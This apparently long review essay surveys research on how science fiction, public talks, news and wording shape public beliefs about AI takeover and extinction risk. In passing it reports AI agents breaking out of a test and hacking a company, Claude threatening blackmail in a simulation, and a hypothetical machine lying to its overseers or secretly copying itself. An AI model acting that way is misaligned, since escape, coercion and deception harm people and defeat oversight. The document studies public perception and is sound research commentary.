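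Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, described on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. In that survey, 500 people read a question in dry military language and another 500 read one about "lethal robots", and the difference between their answers was within the margin of error. Support for a ban also stayed much the same whether or not the question mentioned the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by name.

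With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so a large effect is unlikely, but these experiments could easily have missed a small one. The reminder was probably also weak, because a question about machines that decide to kill people may bring *The Terminator* to mind even without a list of films.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they saw the list of films first. This held only for the most devoted fans. Cultivation and priming together would predict this pattern. The order was random, so the effect of the reminder on these fans is an experimental result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If these fans made up a tenth of the sample, only about 50 of them would have seen the list first and 50 afterwards, and the margin of error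 on the difference would be nearly 20 percentage points.

The link between watching science fiction and opposing autonomous weapons is only a correlation, because people chose for themselves what to watch. People who already distrust machines may choose films in which machines go wrong. Or something else may lead people both to watch science fiction and to oppose the weapons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition in the United States was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military, and men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons. Any of these groups might also watch more science fiction.

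People who watch a lot of science fiction could be more opposed to autonomous weapons than everyone else even if viewing has no effect on anyone. Suppose it has none, and half the population is keen on technology. Of those people, 60 percent watch a lot of science fiction and 70 percent oppose the weapons. In the other half, 20 percent watch a lot and 50 percent oppose the weapons. Then 65 percent of heavy viewers oppose the weapons, compared with 57 percent of everyone else, only because more heavy viewers are keen on technology. Researchers can adjust for a trait like this if they have measured it, but they cannot measure everything.

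Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons. They conclude that Americans probably oppose autonomous weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening. They may be right, though people do not always know where their fears began. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from expecting a takeover. A soldier who has never thought about superintelligence may object to a drone that picks its own targets, because it might mistake a farmer for a fighter.

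### Do frequent viewers fear AI more?

For its survey of American fears in May 2015, Chapman University asked 1,541 adults how afraid they were of AI, of robots that make their own decisions, of robots replacing workers and of people trusting AI to do work. About a quarter were afraid or very afraid. People who watched more science fiction were more fearful, but the correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so viewing accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation in fear. Fear of AI and robots correlated much more strongly with fear of drones (0.36). The true link with science fiction may be somewhat stronger, because the question about viewing also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies.

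Brewer and colleagues had a better design because they questioned 1,205 of their respondents again in the autumn of 2020. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, based on whether people wanted to develop it, fund it or ban it. Science fiction viewing did not predict support in March or a change in support by the autumn. After adjusting for other differences, people whose first thought about AI came from science fiction were also no more hostile to AI than others. These results fit Gamson's account better than they fit cultivation theory.

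Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits, as these predicted scores for the autumn show:

| Other habit | People who rarely watch science fiction | Regular viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follow technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talk about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news were more supportive than other people, and fans who talked a lot about technology were much less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, made the menacing films seem exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because people enjoy discussing a murderous computer more than a helpful one. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. These combinations of habits explained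 less than 1 percent of the differences in support, so their effect was also small.

Frightening stories about a technology can even coexist with support for it. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, frequent viewers of science fiction were more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, although the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned and tortured. They were not significantly more likely to think that anyone would develop it.

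Counting hours of viewing doesn't distinguish *WALL-E* from *The Terminator*, so some researchers have asked people what they think of fictional machines. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey and found that Americans' beliefs about AI on screen were related to their beliefs about AI in general. In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) surveyed 433 people about social robots, which interact with people in humanlike ways. Those who knew of fictional robots they considered bad were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat to humans.

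Horstmann and Krämer's result comes closest to an expectation of takeover, but the causation could run in the opposite direction. Someone who already fears robots may see HAL 9000 in *2001* as a murderer, while another viewer sees a computer given badly written orders. The same problem affects Nader and colleagues' survey, since people who think AI is dangerous have a reason to find dangerous AI on screen realistic.

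### What a single film can do

In an experiment reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview a man building a time machine. Students found the two films equally absorbing.

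Those who had watched the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what service robots for the elderly were like, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot, either for themselves in old age or for a relative. That difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

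Appel and colleagues argue that the film did increase willingness indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that using them fitted their principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the later links in this chain are correlations. They also point out that a clearer idea of the robots might put some people off.

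The film's effect on clarity is less surprising than it sounds, because one question was whether students could name several chores a robot might do for an old person, and they had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do them. The experiment does show that one film can leave a picture in people's minds for at least two weeks without clearly changing what they want. It is weak evidence about the effects of *The Terminator*, because the robot in this film was friendly and the questions were about care for the elderly.

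Menacing pictures alone do not seem to do much either. In an earlier experiment, four members of Brewer's team showed some Americans images of film villains such as Skynet and others images of helpful robots. The images by themselves made no difference to support for AI. Support was lowest when people saw the villains with a text about AI's dangers and highest when they saw the helpful robots with a text about its benefits. Film images may therefore strengthen an argument people are already hearing, and a campaigner would probably use them that way.

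An unrealistic setting also seems to weaken the effect of a story. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which people read stories and then answered questions about the real world. They used some information from fantasy stories in their answers, but less than from stories set in ordinary life.

Dystopian fiction may have more influence on what people think they should do about a bad future. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which such fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to what many had assumed, it did not reduce their political trust or their sense that they could make a difference. The experiments were not about AI, but audiences for *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* also side with an armed resistance, so it would be worth testing whether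 those films make people more willing to justify violence against those who build AI.

### Sixty students in Budapest

The best evidence on how people use films when they think about AI comes from Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

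Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also cited it unprompted. About a third named a film instead of describing what they meant, assuming the interviewer would understand. When asked about a distant and very bad future, one student said, "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *The Terminator* but said it had influenced him anyway, and others knew about machine takeovers from friends or internet jokes.

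Fifty out of 60 is a far larger share than the 11 percent of Americans in Brewer's survey. The samples differ in age, country and date, but the task probably explains most of the gap. The Americans wrote down the first thing that came to mind, while the students talked for at least half an hour and had to imagine a terrible future, which seems to lead people to draw on films.

The seven students who denied any influence may have been right. A person can compare a boring office to a prison without having learned about offices from prison films. But most of the students did take something from science fiction. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. The usual view was that films exaggerate real problems. Students who did not expect a machine dictatorship might still expect people to depend too much on machines. They thought the worst outcomes were unlikely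 and typically placed them 100 to 200 years in the future.

A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If this is common, it could help explain why surveys find so little difference between heavy and light viewers, since these positive reactions would partly offset the fear that films cause in other viewers.

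Students in the second wave relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience. In 2021 and 2022, several had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not consider real AI. By 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Earlier students often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, but hardly anyone in the second wave did.

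Using AI reassured some students, who felt it showed how exaggerated the films were, but others thought that if a chatbot could already talk so fluently, the films might not be so far-fetched. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each wave, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. News coverage of AI had also grown, which may account for part of the shift.

The sample is a more serious limitation, since all 60 students were young, educated and living in a capital city where they studied. Older people may have seen fewer dystopian films, and engineers might rely on technical knowledge rather than films. The students mentioned only Western science fiction, none of it Hungarian, so the results may apply to other countries that import most of their films from Hollywood, but they are a poor guide to countries with strong science fiction traditions of their own.

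Together, the interviews, surveys and experiments favour Gamson's account. Students cited films they did not believe, Americans who thought of science fiction first were no more hostile to AI than others, and *Robot and Frank* gave viewers a clear picture without making them noticeably keener on robots. Priming appears to work only on devoted fans, if at all, and the evidence for cultivation consists of a few weak correlations.

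But cultivation is also the hardest of the three to rule out. Surveys look for it by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, which works only if science fiction has not influenced the light viewers too. It had influenced even the student who had never seen *The Terminator*. Seventy years of stories about rebellious machines could have made everybody somewhat more afraid, in which case frequent viewers would look much like everyone else.

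### The imagination gap

Science fiction most clearly influenced what the students could picture. Vicsek and Pinter asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one. The bad futures often resembled film plots. One student described everything in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and then a robot dictatorship with the remaining people living in small communities. The good futures were mostly lists of improvements, such as better hospitals and schools, or slightly better versions of existing things, like robots that cook and wash the dishes.

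The imagination gap is people's tendency to find bad AI futures easier to describe in detail than good ones. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to describe, and a smaller group said the good one was. Some of that smaller group may have been expressing a hope, as one said the good future was easier because he wanted it to happen.

The students thought a moderately good future more achievable than a disaster, so their expectations can't explain the gap. Vicsek and Pinter argue that the students lacked models of good futures. The interviews contained only a few references to science fiction as a source of good futures, and one was to *Elysium*, in which the rich live comfortably in orbit while everyone else is stuck on a ruined Earth. Some students borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

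But films may not be the whole cause. Disasters could be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, because they unfold as a sequence of events, which contentment mostly lacks. Researchers could check by asking people to imagine the best and worst futures for something film-makers ignore, such as pensions. If the gap between the two were as wide as it is for AI, science fiction would explain little of it.

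Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically because people who can describe only bad futures can say what they want governments to prevent, but not what they want AI to be for. As a remedy, they suggest "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that could lead there. They also warn that positive visions may reflect the interests of rich countries or help technology companies improve their image. The second danger is real, because companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to promote such visions.

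### When a real danger resembles a film

Science fiction could also make people too calm. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like the plot of a film. The students they interviewed did something similar by placing the worst outcomes a century or two away, too far off for most people to feel any urgency. The last interviews took place in February 2025, well before AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, so students today might choose an earlier date.

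Experts may make the same mistake. Almost all the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. Most considered the AI of the time narrow and nowhere near that level, which was a sensible reason for doubt. Superintelligence's resemblance to fiction or religious prophecy would have been a poor reason.

It is hard to say how often people dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. About a third of Americans gave seriously worried answers about extinction in the autumn of 2026, so decades of films have not made the idea a joke to everyone. One reader of Carpenter's article on Duck of Minerva objected that the phrase "killer robots" would remind people of *The Terminator* and make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that the survey had tested for both fear and ridicule, and that the phrase had little effect either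 way. However, an average effect close to zero could also mean that the phrase frightened some people and amused about as many others. Researchers could test this by describing the same danger from superintelligence to two groups, mentioning *The Terminator* to only one, and asking both how likely the danger is and how soon it might come. If the film frightened some people and amused others, answers would be more spread out in the group that was reminded of it, even if the two averages were the same.

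## What happens when people hear the case for extinction risk

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University where Nate Soares argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Half of them answered the same questions before and after the event. Unlike the studies of films, this survey shows how an audience responds to an explicit argument for extinction risk.

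### An evening at Harvard

Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that chatbots might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

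*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges: under 5 percent, 5 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, 80 to 95, or above 95. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so an answer of 40 to 60 percent counted as 50.

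Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent and the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median rose more partly because of the survey's answer ranges. It is the middle person's answer, which could take only seven values, so it could jump 20 points if a few people near the middle moved up one range.

Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and six moved down. That result is about 3,700 times as probable if each of these people had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, as it is if up and down were equally likely, 0.5³⁵. Chance is a poor explanation for the rise, but the calculation cannot show whether a good argument or a charming speaker caused it.

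The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, so it is very weak evidence that experts became less worried. The larger rise among newcomers is better supported, and a lower starting point doesn't explain it, because all the groups started with similar estimates. People who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account before they arrived. However, attendees rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, and people shaken by the talk may have decided they had known less than they thought.

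Confidence in the estimates also rose most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, and interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive case for a false conclusion could have the same effect, especially on people who don't yet know the best objections.

The study had no control group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and a more sceptical audience might have reacted differently. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5 percent. The Harvard question was broader, because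 it included disempowerment and had no deadline, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

An experiment with a control group gives better evidence that warnings can change people's minds. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the experiment, which Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to the control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

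The frightening article raised readers' perception of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk "extremely high", or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share choosing 1 was a third of that in the control group. Readers found the article less credible than the others, which probably reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and fear was not clearly the best way to win that support. Support was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not significant. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

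Johanna advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

### Why experts barely moved

AI experts responded much less to what they read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages:

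- a summary by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who described the "gorilla problem", of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals;
- an extract from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention existential risk and served as the comparison.

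Experts moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Even the most dramatic passage had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. One participant complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field found that experts' opinions clustered around two views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety research. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the other experts.

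Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried about AI also have more reason to study its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, which they had presumably joined because the subject concerned them. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading one of the arguments should have changed more minds, although people can learn only a little about the subject from a passage that takes less than five minutes to read.

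The studies also used "expert" differently. At Harvard it meant someone very familiar with the arguments about existential risk. Field's experts knew about machine learning, and 63 percent of them had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Many were therefore new to the argument, like the people at Harvard whose estimates rose most, but they did not react the same way.

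The engineers' technical knowledge may have given them objections that the Harvard newcomers lacked. But the newcomers had also chosen to attend, and they spent an hour with the author in person, while the engineers spent a few minutes alone with a text. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign both engineers and members of the public to hear either Soares's talk or an unrelated one.

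### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Many critics object to extinction warnings, even when the warnings persuade people, because they think these distract from the harm AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A British House of Lords committee similarly said that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

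This objection contains two claims. The first is that someone who reads about extinction might worry less about biased software or lost jobs. The second is that governments, newspapers and charities might spend their limited time and money on the wrong danger, even if every voter still cared about both kinds of harm.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep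 the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected these ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
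| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without a correction, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

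The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible, but when the June participants also rated it on a ten-point scale, the 0.31-point increase was not significant after the correction. Most ratings of immediate harm rose, whereas the distraction claim predicts a fall. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in its expected impact in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. That fall did not recur in June, and the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments don't rule out a small distraction effect on individuals, but they provide little evidence of one. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

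Participants could give every danger a ten, so the ratings did not force them to choose between dangers. People who call extinction talk a distraction are usually thinking of competition for scarce things, such as a minister's time or the front page of a newspaper. Participants also saw only five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage.

Some readers have drawn wider conclusions from the study than it supports. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the distraction claim "simply" untrue. Hoes herself is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments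 are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

What governments have done does not settle the matter either. In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. A few days later, Britain held an international summit that focused mostly on catastrophic risks. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings about extinction.

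Extinction talk could also do harm by dividing people politically. Merve Hickok, who heads the American nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that the money flowing to opposing camps has polarised the field. She thinks this has weakened policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. But present and future harms can also support the same case, as in the eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI, which combined injuries to teenagers with a demand about self-improving AI. Researchers could test the claim about institutions by counting hearings, grants and news reports on subjects such as discrimination before and after interest in extinction surges.

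### Why worry rarely becomes action

Extinction may be a poor subject for campaigners who want people to sign petitions, call their representatives and vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects, and admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms explain reactions to AI.

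In October 2025, researchers tested which messages Americans find most motivating. They had 1,063 people compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health also scored poorly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence can make a whole theme look weak.

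This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much more effective those messages would be in practice. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 21 percent of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 20 percent. If everybody found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it would win every comparison, yet a campaign would gain almost nothing by switching to it. The participants also only chose between messages and did not have to act on them.

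Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations that campaign or try to influence policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The authors want public pressure over jobs and children to produce rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction, so they have an interest in finding that such a campaign would work. But they also take extinction seriously, and their result is unfavourable to the message that first motivated many people in their own field.

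A British trial's results are consistent with this. According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may help explain why a frightening message can change people's beliefs without leading them to act.

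The polls of 2026 fit part of this account. Extinction came last of five risks in the ABC poll, and most voters who told The Argument's pollsters that extinction was likely did not name AI among their top issues. But Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. That is hard to reconcile with the autumn results, in which roughly one-third of Americans gave seriously worried answers. Mentioning death does not always drive an audience away, either. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

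People may not know what they could do about extinction. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on the subject, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project was dropped. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition is much easier than marching. But the petitioners also had a nearby project they could hope to stop, whereas one citizen has little influence over whether several companies build superintelligence. The experiment with hopeful articles offers some support for this explanation, since people were more willing to back regulation when they thought it would work.

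### Making a distant danger feel close

Personal stories might overcome one of the three barriers, the lack of any connection to people's own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI system that helps people write about how a policy problem would affect them. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the system uses the answers to invent the opening of a story. As they continue the story, the system suggests short phrases, which they can accept or ignore.

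In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, those using the system wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups either read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing a personal story made the problem feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average writer would feel closer to the problem than about 64 percent of readers. Writing also increased support for action compared with reading, but this effect varied much more by topic, from 0.16 standard deviations for science funding to 0.54 for satellites. As at Harvard, the effects tended to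 be larger among people who knew less about the subject.

Neither experiment concerned an AI takeover, which might be harder to make personal, because if everyone dies at once, nobody has a later life to write about. A gradual loss of control would give people more to write about. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, could describe the day she thinks the hospital's software has chosen the wrong drug and finds that nobody on the staff has the authority to overrule it. Writing the scene might make the danger feel closer to her, but it would not be evidence that the danger was more likely, and the same technique could make a false alarm feel just as close.

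## How experience, trust and ideas about machine minds shape expectations

People who hear the case for extinction risk already have some idea of what a machine is. A takeover may seem more believable to someone who suspects that a chatbot has wishes of its own than to someone who thinks of AI as an elaborate calculator. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities, such as planning or feeling, to another being or machine. People's experience of using AI and their trust in the companies that make it may also affect what they expect.

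### Why stories give machines both a will and feelings

Takeover stories often give machines both autonomy, the ability to act on their own goals, and sentience, the ability to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The rebellious Robots of *R.U.R.* have both. HAL apparently does too, since it kills for its mission and then says it is afraid.

To take over, a machine needs to be able to act, but it doesn't need to feel. Bostrom's paperclip maker would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner can find its way around a room, though few people think it has feelings. A machine that feels but can't act on its feelings is harder to picture.

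Fiction writers have good reasons to link autonomy with sentience in machines. Suffering gives a machine a motive to rebel, and it gives the audience someone to pity. People also link the two outside fiction. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people attributed more sentience to simple figures after watching them move purposefully around a screen. In another study, people who learned that an unseen being had emotions or perceptions assumed that it could also move about independently.

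It is usually safe to assume that an animal that pursues goals can also feel, but the same assumption can mislead people about machines. Someone who is sure that computers can't feel may conclude that they can't pursue goals either, and so dismiss the possibility of an AI takeover for a bad reason.

### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues separated autonomy from sentience in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until somebody turns it on. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and is content for a long time afterwards, while the non-sentient Corion feels nothing. In every version, Corion's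 boss then blames it for a mistake and tells it to work overtime.

Participants rated whether AI in general might harm people, including future generations, and whether AIs deserve respect and fair treatment.

| Experiment | People | What varied | Perceived threat from AI | Moral concern for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Rose | Rose |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Rose | Rose clearly on one of two measures |
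| 3 | 741 | Both | Rose with autonomy only | Rose with sentience, and with autonomy on one of two measures |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Rose with autonomy only | Rose with either |

Autonomy increased the perceived threat slightly in every experiment. The increase was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first, and in the fourth and largest, autonomy explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in people's answers. However, Corion shows very mild independence, since it only neglects its calculations to read about the weather. A machine that lied to the people it worked for or secretly copied itself would presumably frighten people more.

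Sentience increased the perceived threat only in the second experiment, in which readers were not told whether Corion was autonomous. They seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, since they rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy, on a 100-point scale, than the one without feelings. In the last two experiments everyone was told whether Corion was autonomous, and its feelings made no clear difference to the perceived threat. The most likely explanation is that people fear a feeling machine mainly because they assume it will be autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues favour a similar account, but they point out that ChatGPT had appeared by the third experiment and may have changed how people reacted.

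Autonomy made people more worried about AI and also more inclined to treat it well. People can fear a being and still want others to treat it fairly. In the fourth experiment, moral concern was lowest for a Corion with neither property, and it was only slightly higher for a Corion with both properties than for a Corion with one.

Autonomy made no difference to support for banning advanced AI in any experiment, while sentience raised support in the second, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth.

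### Describing machines in human terms

Critics complain that describing AI with words like "thinks" and "decides" gives readers an exaggerated idea of what machines are. If so, such words might also make people expect to lose control of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 American adults with no background in computer science.

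Each participant read a packet of excerpts from three articles. Two packets covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Two more packets, with the same difference in wording, covered recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The fifth packet, "Doomsday", warned of catastrophic risks. It included an article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned of AI's dangers, and an account of a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

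Before reading, participants rated their agreement with three statements about human control, for example that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they rated three different statements, for example that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The groups started within 0.06 points of one another on a five-point scale, and agreement fell in every group.

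| Packet | People | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like terms | 175 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain terms | 162 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like terms | 191 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain terms | 190 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 |

The later statements made stronger claims, so these falls do not show that reading reassured anyone. People probably find it easier to believe that they will depend on AI than that they will be unable to switch it off.

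Comparing the groups is still fair, since they all answered the same questions. Human-like language made a difference of about 0.03 points, averaged over the two technologies. Hou and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. The results were about seven times as probable if the language had no effect as if it had an effect of the sort they considered plausible. For language models alone the ratio was only about two, which they treat as inconclusive, so a small effect is still possible there. One reading session is also weak evidence about the effect of reading headlines for years.

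The subject of the articles mattered more than the language. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Both language-model packets included the claim that nobody fully understands these systems, and one of the statements readers later rated was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. Some readers may simply have agreed with what they had just read.

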